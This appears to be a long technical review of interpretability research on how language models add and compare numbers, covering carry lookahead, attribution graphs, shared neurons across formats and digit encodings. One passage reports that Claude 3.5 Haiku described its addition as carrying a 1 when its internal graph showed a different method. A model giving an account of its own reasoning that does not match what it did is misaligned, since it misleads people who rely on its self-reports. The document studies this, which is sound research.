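Neither random guessing nor a fixed guess seems to explain these scores. Random guessing would give about 50% on both sets, and with 100 sums in a set, scores of 71% or more would be very unlikely. A model that always assumed no carry after a nine would get every sum in set 3 wrong and every sum in set 5 right, and a model that always assumed a carry would do the reverse. Mistral-7B does slightly better when there is a carry and Gemma-7B slightly better when there isn't, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

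The scores are consistent with the models working out the carry on some of these sums and guessing on the rest. If half of the guesses are right, Mistral-7B would have to work out the carry on about 48% of the sums in the two sets, and Gemma-7B on about 67%. Some information about the units column must therefore reach the hundreds digit. The rule describes where the models are unreliable but not how they get most of those sums right, so it can't predict which sums with a nine will fail.

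### Why 97.4% seems to match

The most striking number in *The Lookahead Limitation* is a prediction that models will write the first digit of a two-operand sum correctly 97.4% of the time. Two digits can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18. The rule is certain for 18 of them and right half of the time for the value 9:

$$\frac{18\times1+1\times0.5}{19}=0.974$$

On 5,000 sums, Gemma-7B got 97.12% of first digits right without a worked example and 98.04% with one. Mistral-7B got 94.60% and 97.46%. Baeumel and colleagues describe the match as almost exact.

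Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 but only one pair adds up to 0, so the calculation is wrong to treat all 19 values as equally likely. If every digit is equally common, the tens digits add up to 9 in 10% of sums, not 1 in 19, and the rule predicts 95%. That is close to Mistral-7B's result without an example but clearly too low for the other three results, since chance would typically move the figure by only about 0.3 percentage points with 5,000 sums.

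Mistral-7B with an example and Gemma-7B in both settings score higher than a one-digit lookahead allows. When the tens digits add up to nine, the units produce a carry in 45% of cases. A model that couldn't see the units would do best by always assuming no carry, which is right in 55% of these sums and gives 95.5% accuracy overall. So in these three cases the models can't be relying on the tens column alone, unless the test happened to contain unusually few sums whose tens digits add up to nine.

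The original figure seems to match because two mistakes nearly cancel. The paper uses about half the true frequency of nines and about twice the models' failure rate on them. At the true frequency, about 10% of sums are difficult, and Mistral-7B's scores on sets 3 and 5 give a failure rate of about 26% on those sums, for a loss of 2.6 points. The paper uses a frequency of one in 19 and a failure rate of 50%, which also gives a loss of 2.6 points.

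The rule also doesn't explain all of Mistral-7B's errors without a worked example. The model got 5.4% of first digits wrong, and sums with a nine should account for only about half of those errors. The rest would have to come from easy sums, yet the model got the hundreds digit right in all 300 easy sums in the five sets, which also came without worked examples. That would be extremely unlikely if it failed on 3% of easy sums, so the two collections of sums must differ in some way that the rule doesn't cover.

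### From two numbers to eleven

With more numbers to add, carries can be larger, and more column sums leave the carry in doubt. For four operands, the largest possible carry $c_{\max}$ is 3, so the rule is uncertain whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits sum to 28. The carry into the hundreds is 2 if the units carry 0 or 1 into the tens, and 3 if they carry 2 or 3. Here they carry 2, so the answer is 901, and the rule gives the right first digit half of the time.

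Baeumel and colleagues again count each possible column sum once and predict 87.8% for four operands. The correct figure is easier to find than theirs. If one operand's digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so is the last digit of the column sum, however many operands there are. The rule is therefore uncertain with probability $c_{\max}/10$ and predicts an accuracy of

$$1-\frac{c_{\max}(k)}{20}$$

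which is 85% for four operands and 55% for ten or eleven.

The table compares both versions with the models' accuracy on the first digit when given one worked example. It also shows the best accuracy a one-digit lookahead could achieve by always choosing the likelier carry instead of choosing at random.

| Operands | Rule as published | Rule with even digits | Best one-digit lookahead | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
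|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 90% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95.1% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 95.1% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

Gemma-7B beats the published version of the rule at every length in the table, and the corrected version by more, although Baeumel and colleagues expected the rule to set an upper bound. The last calculated column shows how it could do so with three or more operands. With four, for example, a column sum ending in 7 almost never gains an extra carry, because the column to its right would have to carry 3, which happens only about 2% of the time. A 50/50 guess there ignores information that a one-digit lookahead already provides.

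The actual accuracy limit of a one-digit lookahead hardly falls as operands are added, but the models' accuracy falls steeply, so a shallow lookahead can't explain the decline by itself. The units digit gives stronger evidence of another cause. It needs no carry or lookahead, so models following the rule should always get it right. But with four operands and one worked example, Mistral-7B got it right only 65.7% of the time and Gemma-7B 72.8%, both lower than their scores on the first digit. These models have trouble adding four digits in a single column, even when no carry comes in.

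Without a worked example in the prompt, the models are much less accurate than the rule predicts. With seven operands, the corrected rule predicts 70% accuracy on the first digit, but Mistral-7B reached 50.7% and Gemma-7B 35.7%. With eleven, Mistral-7B reached 5.4% and Gemma-7B 12.2%. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge this gap on long lists and suspect that such sums are rare in training data.

For long lists, even a good match with the rule's predictions would be weak evidence. Eleven operands between 100 and 899 always have a four-digit total. If the operands are spread evenly over that range, the total falls between 5,000 and 5,999 about 49% of the time. A model that always started its answer with 5 would score about 49% without doing any addition, close to the 55% that the rule predicts. For five operands, always starting with 2 would score about 67%, not far below Mistral-7B's 70.8%.

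### When one token holds the whole answer

Llama 3 8B got every hundreds digit right in sets 3 and 5, where the other two models failed most. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so the probes could read all three digits from its state before it answered.

To see whether Llama 3 would make the same mistake across a gap between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it sums of six-digit numbers. The model splits 231234 into 231 and 234 and writes the answer in two tokens as well. To write the first, it has to know whether the lower three digits produce a carry. The researchers built three sets of 100 sums:

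1. In 111234+111514, nothing carries.
2. In 111721+111435, the hundreds digits add up to 11, so they send a carry straight into the thousands.
3. In 111382+111634, the hundreds digits add up to nine, and a carry from the tens cascades through them.

Llama 3 did well on the first two sets, but its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on the third, as the rule predicts. No set had hundreds digits that add up to nine without a carry, the equivalent of set 5. The drop is therefore equally consistent with random guessing about the carry, a tendency to assume no carry, and the partly successful guessing of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

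Baeumel and colleagues' results support the claim that models are prone to errors on carries that cross from one token to another. Llama 3 handled cascading carries within a token almost perfectly. This claim is narrower than the paper's own conclusion, that models use a one-digit lookahead however numbers are tokenized.

This narrower claim fits the dropped-carry test on GPT-J, whose answers are single tokens, so no carry has to pass between tokens. The lookahead rule would explain too few of GPT-J's errors in any case. With two-digit operands, the rule leaves a carry uncertain only when the tens digits add up to nine, as in 45+58. That is true of 1,000 of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, and GPT-J failed on 1,950 of the 10,000. Even if it failed on all 1,000 of those sums, nearly half of its errors would remain unexplained.

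### Networks trained only to add

Small networks showed the cascading-carry failure before anyone tested it in language models. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on five-digit sums with one token per digit. It reports that the model computes most digits of the answer from three columns. One attention head handles the digit's own column, ignoring carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right makes a carry, adds up to nine, or does neither. A third checks whether the column to the right of that one makes a carry. The MLP then looks up the result from 60 possible combinations, though Quirke and Barez didn't confirm this step by experiment.

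Such a network can carry a one through a single column whose digits sum to 9, as in 45+55=100, but not through two, as in 445+555=1000. Quirke and Barez found high error on the second kind of sum, even though they had made such sums more common in the training data.

They write that their analysis predicted this rare failure and that experiments then proved it. If so, this is an early example of using a mechanism to predict where errors occur. But they first report the failure while interpreting noisy training curves, before they describe the algorithm, so a reader can't confirm that the prediction came first.

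*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, also casts doubt on the mechanism. It reports that the one-layer network answered 555+446 with 0901 instead of 1001. Worked by hand, the 2023 algorithm gives 0001, because it passes the carry from the units through the tens to the hundreds. An algorithm that looks only one column ahead and assumes no carry from a column that sums to nine gives 0901. The follow-up describes the old network in roughly these simpler terms. If that is right, this network did use a fixed guess for columns that sum to nine, unlike Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

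Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 slightly larger networks, mostly with two or three layers, on data with many cascades. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million sums. The researchers found that the accurate networks sort each column into one of three classes: 1 (a certain carry), 0 (certainly no carry) and U (uncertain, because the digits add up to nine). To combine two neighbouring columns, the network keeps the left column's class unless that is U, in which case it takes the right column's. For 147+255, the tens are U and the units are 1, so the result is 1, and the hundreds digit becomes 1+2+1=4.

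Repeating this step resolves a cascade of any length, so a network can write from left to right without missing carries. The accurate networks had more layers, and they also had far more practice on cascades than a language model is likely to get from ordinary text. The study doesn't separate the effects of layers and practice.

### A sharp rule or a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues offer a different explanation of why nines are dangerous. They studied Qwen3-4B, a 2025 Alibaba model with digit tokens, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model doesn't look at one column but estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

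$$\Phi=\frac{t_{1}}{10}+\frac{t_{2}}{100}+\frac{t_{3}}{1000}+\dots$$

In this formula, $t_1$ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, $t_2$ that of the column after it, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. The model's estimate includes random noise, so errors should cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues report that the errors follow this pattern.

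For 147+255, $\Phi$ is 0.9+0.12=1.02, which is just above the threshold. For 147+293, it is 1.40, which is safe. The two accounts agree on both sums, but they disagree on others:

| Sum | Tens digits | Units digits | Carry potential | One-digit rule | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149+249 | 8 | 18 | 0.98 | safe | risky |
| 150+240 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | coin flip | less risky |

Comparing sets 2 and 5 gives a rough test of whether only the carry potential matters for Mistral-7B. If the digits in set 2 are spread evenly, about 20 of its 100 sums have tens digits that add up to 8. Their carry potential is between 0.90 and 0.98, close to the range of 0.90 to 0.99 in set 5. If only the potential mattered, Mistral-7B should have failed on about six of these 20 sums, as it did on 29% of set 5, but it failed on none. This favours the one-digit rule for Mistral-7B, although the noisy estimate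 could still be right for Qwen3-4B and could explain why Mistral-7B gets most sums with a nine right. Accuracy for each pair of column sums would settle the question, but Baeumel and colleagues report only averages for each set.

Newer commercial models also make carry errors when a column's total is close to 10. On pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, *AI-rithmetic* attributes 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to either misaligned digits or close carry failures, which are wrong carries from a column that totals 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. Most of these errors are close carry failures in Claude Opus 4.1 and misalignments in the other two models.

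Only about half of these close carries are uncertain under the one-digit rule. A column whose digits add up to 8 totals 9 when it receives a carry, but the rule treats it as safe. The rule also treats a column as safe when its digits add up to 10 and it receives no carry. The paper counts these cases together with columns whose digits add up to 9, so its totals can't distinguish the one-digit rule from a noisy estimate.

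*AI-rithmetic* also proposes a way to calculate how often a model will get a sum wrong. If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2%, for example, a model would solve 74% of sums with 15 close carries, a typical count for numbers of about 75 digits. The researchers fitted $p$ to sums with exactly 15 close carries and checked where in each answer the first carry error fell. The fit was good for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and looser for others, several of which were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

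This formula gives every sum a failure probability from its operands alone, so a researcher could rank unseen sums by risk and measure precision and recall. *AI-rithmetic* doesn't report that test. If failures are independent and random, the ranking can't fully predict them, because two sums with the same number of close carries would be equally likely to fail.

The noisy estimate doesn't extend to multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to the multiplication errors of small Qwen3.5 models, and it did worse than a flat line that ignores the carry potential. Carries are much larger and more variable in multiplication. The potential stays below 3 when three numbers are added, but it can reach 17 when two two-digit numbers are multiplied.

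## Whether the same machinery serves sums in words, code and other text

Most of the evidence comes from bare prompts such as "36+59=". In ordinary use, sums also appear inside sentences, tables and programs. Results from bare prompts apply to those cases only if the model adds in the same way, and even then it may get different sums wrong.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which map the steps behind one answer to one prompt. Making a graph takes four steps:

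1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many fire for something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6.
2. Run the prompt through the substitute, keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding a correction wherever the substitute is inaccurate.
3. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the answer's score, and discard the weak links.
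4. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they publish are successes.

For 36+59, the graph contains two paths. One estimates the total, going from features for numbers near 57, through a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", to one for totals near 92. The other finds the last digit, going from a feature for operands ending in 9, through one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", to one for totals ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The Fourier account has much the same division between approximate size and exact remainder.

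Lindsey and colleagues call the 6+9 feature a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A simple calculation shows why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If it reads the two operands directly, that sum has the form $f(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)$, so

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

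A feature that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't represent "the total is 5". Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and later features can combine them.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95 for 36 + 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. The researchers suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, separately from learning to do it. The graph therefore implies that errors will come from misjudging the total, rather than from losing a carry as Claude's explanation would imply.

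Lindsey and colleagues had no natural errors to study, because Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Anthropic's tests. They caused errors instead by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for an operand ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 would make sense if the model had added the other operand's last digit, 9, to itself. But then suppressing the features for the 9 should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91. The graph correctly implied which digit would change, but not what it would change to.

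### Adding 6 and 9 in a journal citation

The 6+9 feature also fires in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues looked through passages where it was active and found that there was often a reason to expect a number ending in 5:

- **Astronomical measurements.** A period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one ends at minute 45.
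- **A table of costs.** The figures rise by about $9,000 a month, and the entry after $26,880 begins with 35.
- **An academic citation.** The text gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959+36 is 1995.

The graph for the citation contained five of the features the researchers recognised from plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 or in years ending in 0. When they suppressed the 6+9 feature, the predicted year changed. When they replaced it with a 9+9 feature, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8. This is a correct prediction of the effect of damage (grade d), and a fairly demanding one, because the researchers could define the feature on plain sums and then predict its effect in a very different text.

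But they report this experiment for only one citation. They also found the passages by searching for places where the feature fires, which shows what its firing tends to mean, but not how often the model uses the feature when a text calls for adding 6 and 9, or how often the resulting number is right. Measuring those rates would require a set of tables and citations with known answers.

Sums in ordinary text can also go wrong in ways that plain sums can't. The number 1959 isn't in the citation, so the model has to recall it and recognise that it should add 36. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does either. If it recalled the wrong founding year, it could add correctly and still give the wrong date. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often computed the right total for a calendar question but failed to convert it into a month.

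A sum may also be one step in a longer calculation. Claude correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4+5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed the multiplication when other features indicate that the expression continues. If those other features were too weak, the model might answer 9, an error that no account of plain addition explains.

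### Neurons that three formats share

Naganna and colleagues compared formats more systematically, in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each problem as a bare sum, a line of Python code and a short word problem. For each format and operation, they ranked the MLP neurons in the model's later layers by their effect on the answer, using 100 problems that the model had solved. Then they looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

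In Llama 3 8B, all three formats shared 784 neurons for addition and between 733 and 803 for each of the other operations. If each format's set was the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, as the method suggests, the shared neurons are about a quarter of its 3,200. Three random sets of that size would share less than one neuron on average. The overlap was proportionally largest when only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer were kept, so the most influential neurons are also the ones formats are most likely to share.

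Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the model relies on the shared neurons. They first kept those neurons intact and replaced the activity of all other MLP neurons in the later layers with its average. For addition and subtraction, the model recovered almost its full score for the right answer with roughly 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, while multiplication and division improved more gradually. When they instead averaged the activity of only the shared neurons, the score fell rapidly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

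Both tests left the attention heads and the early layers intact, so they can't show whether the formats also share the earlier steps. They also used only problems that the model solves, and they measured faithfulness with a score like Nikankin and colleagues', which can hide small differences between answers.

A shared neuron doesn't always follow the same rule in every format. Naganna and colleagues labelled the neurons separately for each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' types of rule. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. For the other operations, 20% to 25% did, compared with 1% to 2% by chance. Partial agreement between the labels was much higher. Naganna and colleagues describe arithmetic as "largely form-invariant" at the level of neurons, but when labels must match exactly, this description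 fits addition far better than the other operations.

### The same neurons with different answers

Despite this overlap, the models' accuracy differs greatly between formats. The table shows how many of the same 2,520 multiplication problems each model solved.

| Model | Bare problem | Python | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
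| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Llama 3 8B fails on 621 of the bare problems but on only 78 in Python, so it must solve at least 543 of the 621 when they appear as code. Even a perfect list of the bare failures would therefore predict the Python failures with a precision of at most 13%. No single adjustment for word problems would work for all three models either, because word problems are harder than bare problems for the two larger models and easier for the smallest.

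Naganna and colleagues repaired failed additions and subtractions by copying the shared neurons' activity from a Python or word version that the model solved into the bare sum that it failed. This needed only about 50 neurons per layer. The same method corrected 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% of failures when the activity came from word problems, but copying from Python gave erratic results that worsened as they copied more neurons. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

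The failed runs therefore had neurons that could produce the right answer, but the activity of those neurons was wrong for that problem. A neuron's output weights are the same in every format, but how strongly it fires can change. Suppose 158 leads 168 by 0.3 in Python, and a neuron for a tens digit of 5 contributes 2 to that lead. If the neuron fires at 80% of that strength on the bare problem, it contributes 1.6, and 168 wins by 0.1. Two formats can thus share every neuron and still fail on different problems.

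Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the activation states of a shared circuit, not from distinct circuits. This explanation is incomplete, because an MLP neuron's activation depends entirely on its input. If the same neuron fires differently on the same operands in two formats, an earlier part of the model must have produced different inputs to it, and the formats could still use different circuits to do that.

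It is also unknown whether the type of error changes with the format. Since the weights stay the same, answers off by ten could be common in all three formats. The failed runs would provide the data to check this, but Naganna and colleagues don't report how the wrong answers differ from the right ones.

### How the operands reach the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the earlier steps do differ. They looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama 3 8B add. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the state at each token with its average over prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This keeps what such prompts have in common but stops a token's state from including the value of another number. In layers 15 and 16, they let only the last token receive information from the others, and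 the rest of the calculation then had to happen at the last token alone.

They tested this reduced model on several wordings. The last column gives its accuracy on the problems that the full model solves.

| Addition prompt | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| "A+B=" | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 99.9% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
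| Word problem about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The same route works for a bare sum and for simple sentences that name the operation, but fails almost completely on word problems and programs. Mamidanna and colleagues think these formats need additional components for understanding language or code.

If the averaging used prompts with the same wording, as in the main experiment, it would preserve the information that the prompt calls for addition, and the reduced model would lack only information about the particular numbers. A narrower explanation may therefore be that the operands reach the last token by a different route in these formats. In the Python program, for example, the value of `a` may first have to travel from the line that defines it to the `a` inside the `print` command.

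Another study of Llama 3 8B suggests that differently worded problems share a step in which the model recognises the operation. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used word problems in which a change such as "buys" to "eats" turns an addition into a subtraction. At the last token, the operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the operands arrived in layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs began calculating at layer 18.

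They then copied the state at the last token from a 5+3 problem into an 11−7 problem. Copying it at layer 14 raised the probability of 18, which is 11+7, so the copy carried the operation but not the numbers. Copying it at layer 18 produced 8, the answer to the first problem. The operation also transferred from a problem with letters instead of numbers. A state from a problem with the answer x−y shifted the answer to a 5+3 problem towards 2, which is 5−3, and this worked about as well when the two problems had unrelated wordings.

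Operands arrive in the same two layers where Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model lets tokens exchange information, so timing alone probably doesn't explain why that model fails on word problems. It more likely fails because, in the full model, tokens exchange information about the numbers before layer 15.

Calculation also limits models' accuracy on word problems. When Cheng and colleagues let Llama 3 8B write out its reasoning, its accuracy rose by 64.8 percentage points on calculation, but by only 11.0 points on setting up the problem with letters in place of numbers. They conclude that calculation is the main limit when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. But Llama 3 8B set up only 45.7% of the problems correctly, so predicting its failures on word problems would also require predicting when it sets up the wrong calculation.

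## How models compare two numbers, and where comparison fails

A question such as "Which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9?" has only one wrong answer, so researchers can test an explanation of how models compare numbers only by whether it predicts which pairs a model gets wrong. They have traced comparison step by step in two older models, GPT-2 small and Alpaca, and have studied how several others encode the numbers they compare. Most of this work began with comparisons that the models get right, or with errors that people had already noticed.

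### Years after 1732

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. It splits such years into two tokens, "17" and "32", so it has to supply a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested it on 10,000 such sentences with different nouns and start years. Its most likely completion was always later than the start year. On average, it gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

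To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement values came from the same sentence with the start year 1701, for which nearly every number is valid. If a component normally raises the numbers above 32, the patched version raises those above 1, including 15 and 20, and the gap in probability shrinks. The circuit they found works as follows:

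1. Seven of the 144 attention heads, in the middle and later layers, copy "32" to the end of the sentence.
2. The first of the last four MLPs processes this information, mostly for the benefit of the three after it.
3. The next two MLPs raise the scores of the numbers above 32.
4. The final MLP mainly raises the first 50 or so numbers after 32, which keeps the war from lasting too long.

No single neuron in these MLPs can make the comparison, because each neuron's pattern of scores is fixed and a pattern that works for 1732 doesn't work for 1760. Ten of the 3,072 neurons in one MLP together produced a rough cutoff at the start year, and 100 or 200 produced a sharper one. Nikankin and colleagues later described arithmetic as split among neurons in a similar way.

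Hanna and colleagues checked the circuit by giving it the real sentence and giving the rest of the model the 1701 version. The gap was 72.7 points, about nine-tenths of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, the gap was −36.6 points, so GPT-2 small favoured invalid years.

The states that enter GPT-2 small's MLPs lie along a curve in order of the start year, which suggests that they encode the year's size. But when the researchers removed all the year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' output, the gap fell only to 64.7 points. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the model depends on this ordering.

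### When the next number should be smaller

Hanna and colleagues then found that the circuit also handled "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and sentences about price ranges, with little contribution from the rest of the model. On a rising list of years, it reproduced only 67.8% of the model's performance, but adding one MLP and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small still favoured larger numbers with two other wordings that call for a smaller one, "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7". The same circuit accounted for more than 90% of this behaviour, and patching its components improved the answers.

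The mechanism explains this mistake well. The heads copy "32" to the end, and the MLPs raise the scores of larger numbers, so neither step depends on whether the sentence gives the start or the end first. Someone who knew these steps could have predicted the mistake, but Hanna and colleagues report it without saying they predicted it.

Knowing the circuit also isn't enough to predict which sentences will activate it. The correct completion of "1732 is smaller than 17" is a number above 32, which the circuit could supply, but GPT-2 small repeats 32 and relies on a different set of heads and MLPs. Someone who expected the circuit to run in every sentence about years would correctly predict the two misuses but not this error.

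GPT-2 small's errors on "ended" and "BC" fit a simpler rule equally well, which is that the model tends to follow numbers with larger ones. When Hanna and colleagues gave it short lists of random four-digit numbers, where any continuation was possible, it mostly continued with a larger number. This preference disappeared only when the lists reached 20 numbers. Someone who had seen these results could have guessed the errors without looking inside the model. The circuit helps explain them, because it also produces the preference for larger numbers on the random lists. Hanna and colleagues studied only GPT-2 small, and they leave open whether larger models use a similar circuit.

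### A price between two bounds

Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, can compare a number with two others at once. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave it a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and told it to answer yes if another price fell within the range and no otherwise. It answered 85% of these questions correctly.

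Wu and colleagues wrote down four ways a model could check whether a price falls within a range. It could store whether the price is above the lower bound, store whether the price satisfies each bound, measure the price's distance from the middle of the range, or treat the range as a single item. All four always give the right answer, so Alpaca's correct answers can't reveal which one it uses, but swapping an intermediate value between questions can. For example, if the range is 2.00 to 8.00 and the price is 1.00, the answer is no. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower bound, copying that value from a question where it is true should change the answer to yes, since 1.00 is still below 8.00.

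The researchers trained a search procedure to find the part of Alpaca's state that best fits each intermediate value, then made the swaps. The answer changed as expected in up to 90% of cases for the lower bound alone and 86% for the two bounds, compared with about 50% for a random part of the state. The other two methods reached 70% and 72%, compared with about 60% for a random part. The lower-bound fit made on the range 5.49 to 8.49 also worked equally well on 2.51 to 5.51, and the two-bound fit made with yes and no as answers worked almost as well with true and false.

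The two-boundary mechanism solves the task perfectly, so it predicts none of the errors Alpaca made on 15% of the questions. Before they had a mechanism, Wu and colleagues knew that Alpaca made errors when the range was narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50, and they excluded those ranges to have reliable behaviour to explain.

Noise in the mechanism probably doesn't explain the errors on very narrow and very wide ranges. Suppose each check is unreliable only for prices within $0.50 of its bound. The unreliable prices then span $2.00 in total, whether the range is 3.00 to 8.00 or 3.00 to 4.00. If prices are spread evenly, the width of the range should hardly affect the error rate.

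Wu and colleagues examined failures within the permitted widths. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, swaps based on the two-boundary mechanism still had the expected effect in up to 71% of cases. They suggest that the same mechanism operates on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer. They didn't list the prices and ranges that should fail, and left the modelling of errors to future work.

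### Digits or size

Which comparisons a model gets wrong may depend on how it encodes the two numbers. If it encodes their size, close numbers are hard to tell apart. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) explains that people show this pattern, comparing 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2, and 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Shah and colleagues found matching effects in language models' number representations in 2023.

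Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue instead that models encode each digit separately. They asked Llama 3 8B to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit.

| Differing digit | Example | Pairs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 121 and 127 | 4,491 | 5.8% |
| Tens | 121 and 171 | 4,491 | 3.1% |
| Hundreds | 121 and 721 | 4,410 | 8.1% |

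The model made the most mistakes when the hundreds digits differed, which is not what a size code predicts. With a size code, it should almost never confuse 121 with 721, which look alike but differ by a factor of about six, and it should have the most trouble with 121 and 127. The result is also hard to explain with a helix, because a model that could read the helix's straight-line component would rarely misjudge a gap of several hundred.

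With this many pairs, the difference between 3.1% and 8.1% is far too large to be chance, although Levy and Geva describe the errors as spread roughly equally over the three digits, as a digit code would imply. The digit code explains why a larger gap in value doesn't reduce errors, but not why the model is least reliable on the hundreds.

Probes trained to read each digit as a position on a circle recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time on average in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers below about 2,000 and tested on 200 others. Probes that read the whole value as a position on a single circle recovered the exact number less than 1% of the time.

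The model could still have a size code even if the exact number is rarely recovered, because many comparisons need only an approximate size. But if the code's errors follow a bell curve, recovering the exact number less than 1% of the time implies a typical error of roughly 40 or more. Comparing 121 with 127 from two such estimates would be right about 54% of the time. Llama 3 8B gets 94% of the units comparisons right, so it must have something more precise, and the digit circles are a good candidate.

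Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles. In "375+0=", they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random guess, and came close in about half. The circles clearly affect the answer, but Levy and Geva accept that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

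On a circle of ten positions, 9 and 0 are neighbours, so a small disturbance can turn one into the other. If the model compared digits by their position on these circles, it should confuse 500 with 509 about as often as 500 with 501, although the first gap is nine times as large. Levy and Geva report errors only by the column that differs, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

The researchers used the digit code to explain these errors only after seeing where they fell, so the explanation is after the fact (grade a). They had seen a similar pattern in long sums. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by multiples of 10 or 100, and with four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, added 15 numbers, its errors were also mostly multiples of 10.

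### 9.11 against 9.9

Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers. For decimals, the errors a digit code predicts depend on how the model lines up the digits. If it starts from the decimal point, it compares the 1 in 9.11 with the 9 in 9.9 and correctly picks 9.9 as larger. If it treats the digits after the point as whole numbers, it compares 11 with 9 and picks 9.11. Since 9.9 is 8.7% larger than 9.11, a model with a size code should confuse them about as often as 911 and 990, and less often than 9.8 and 9.9.

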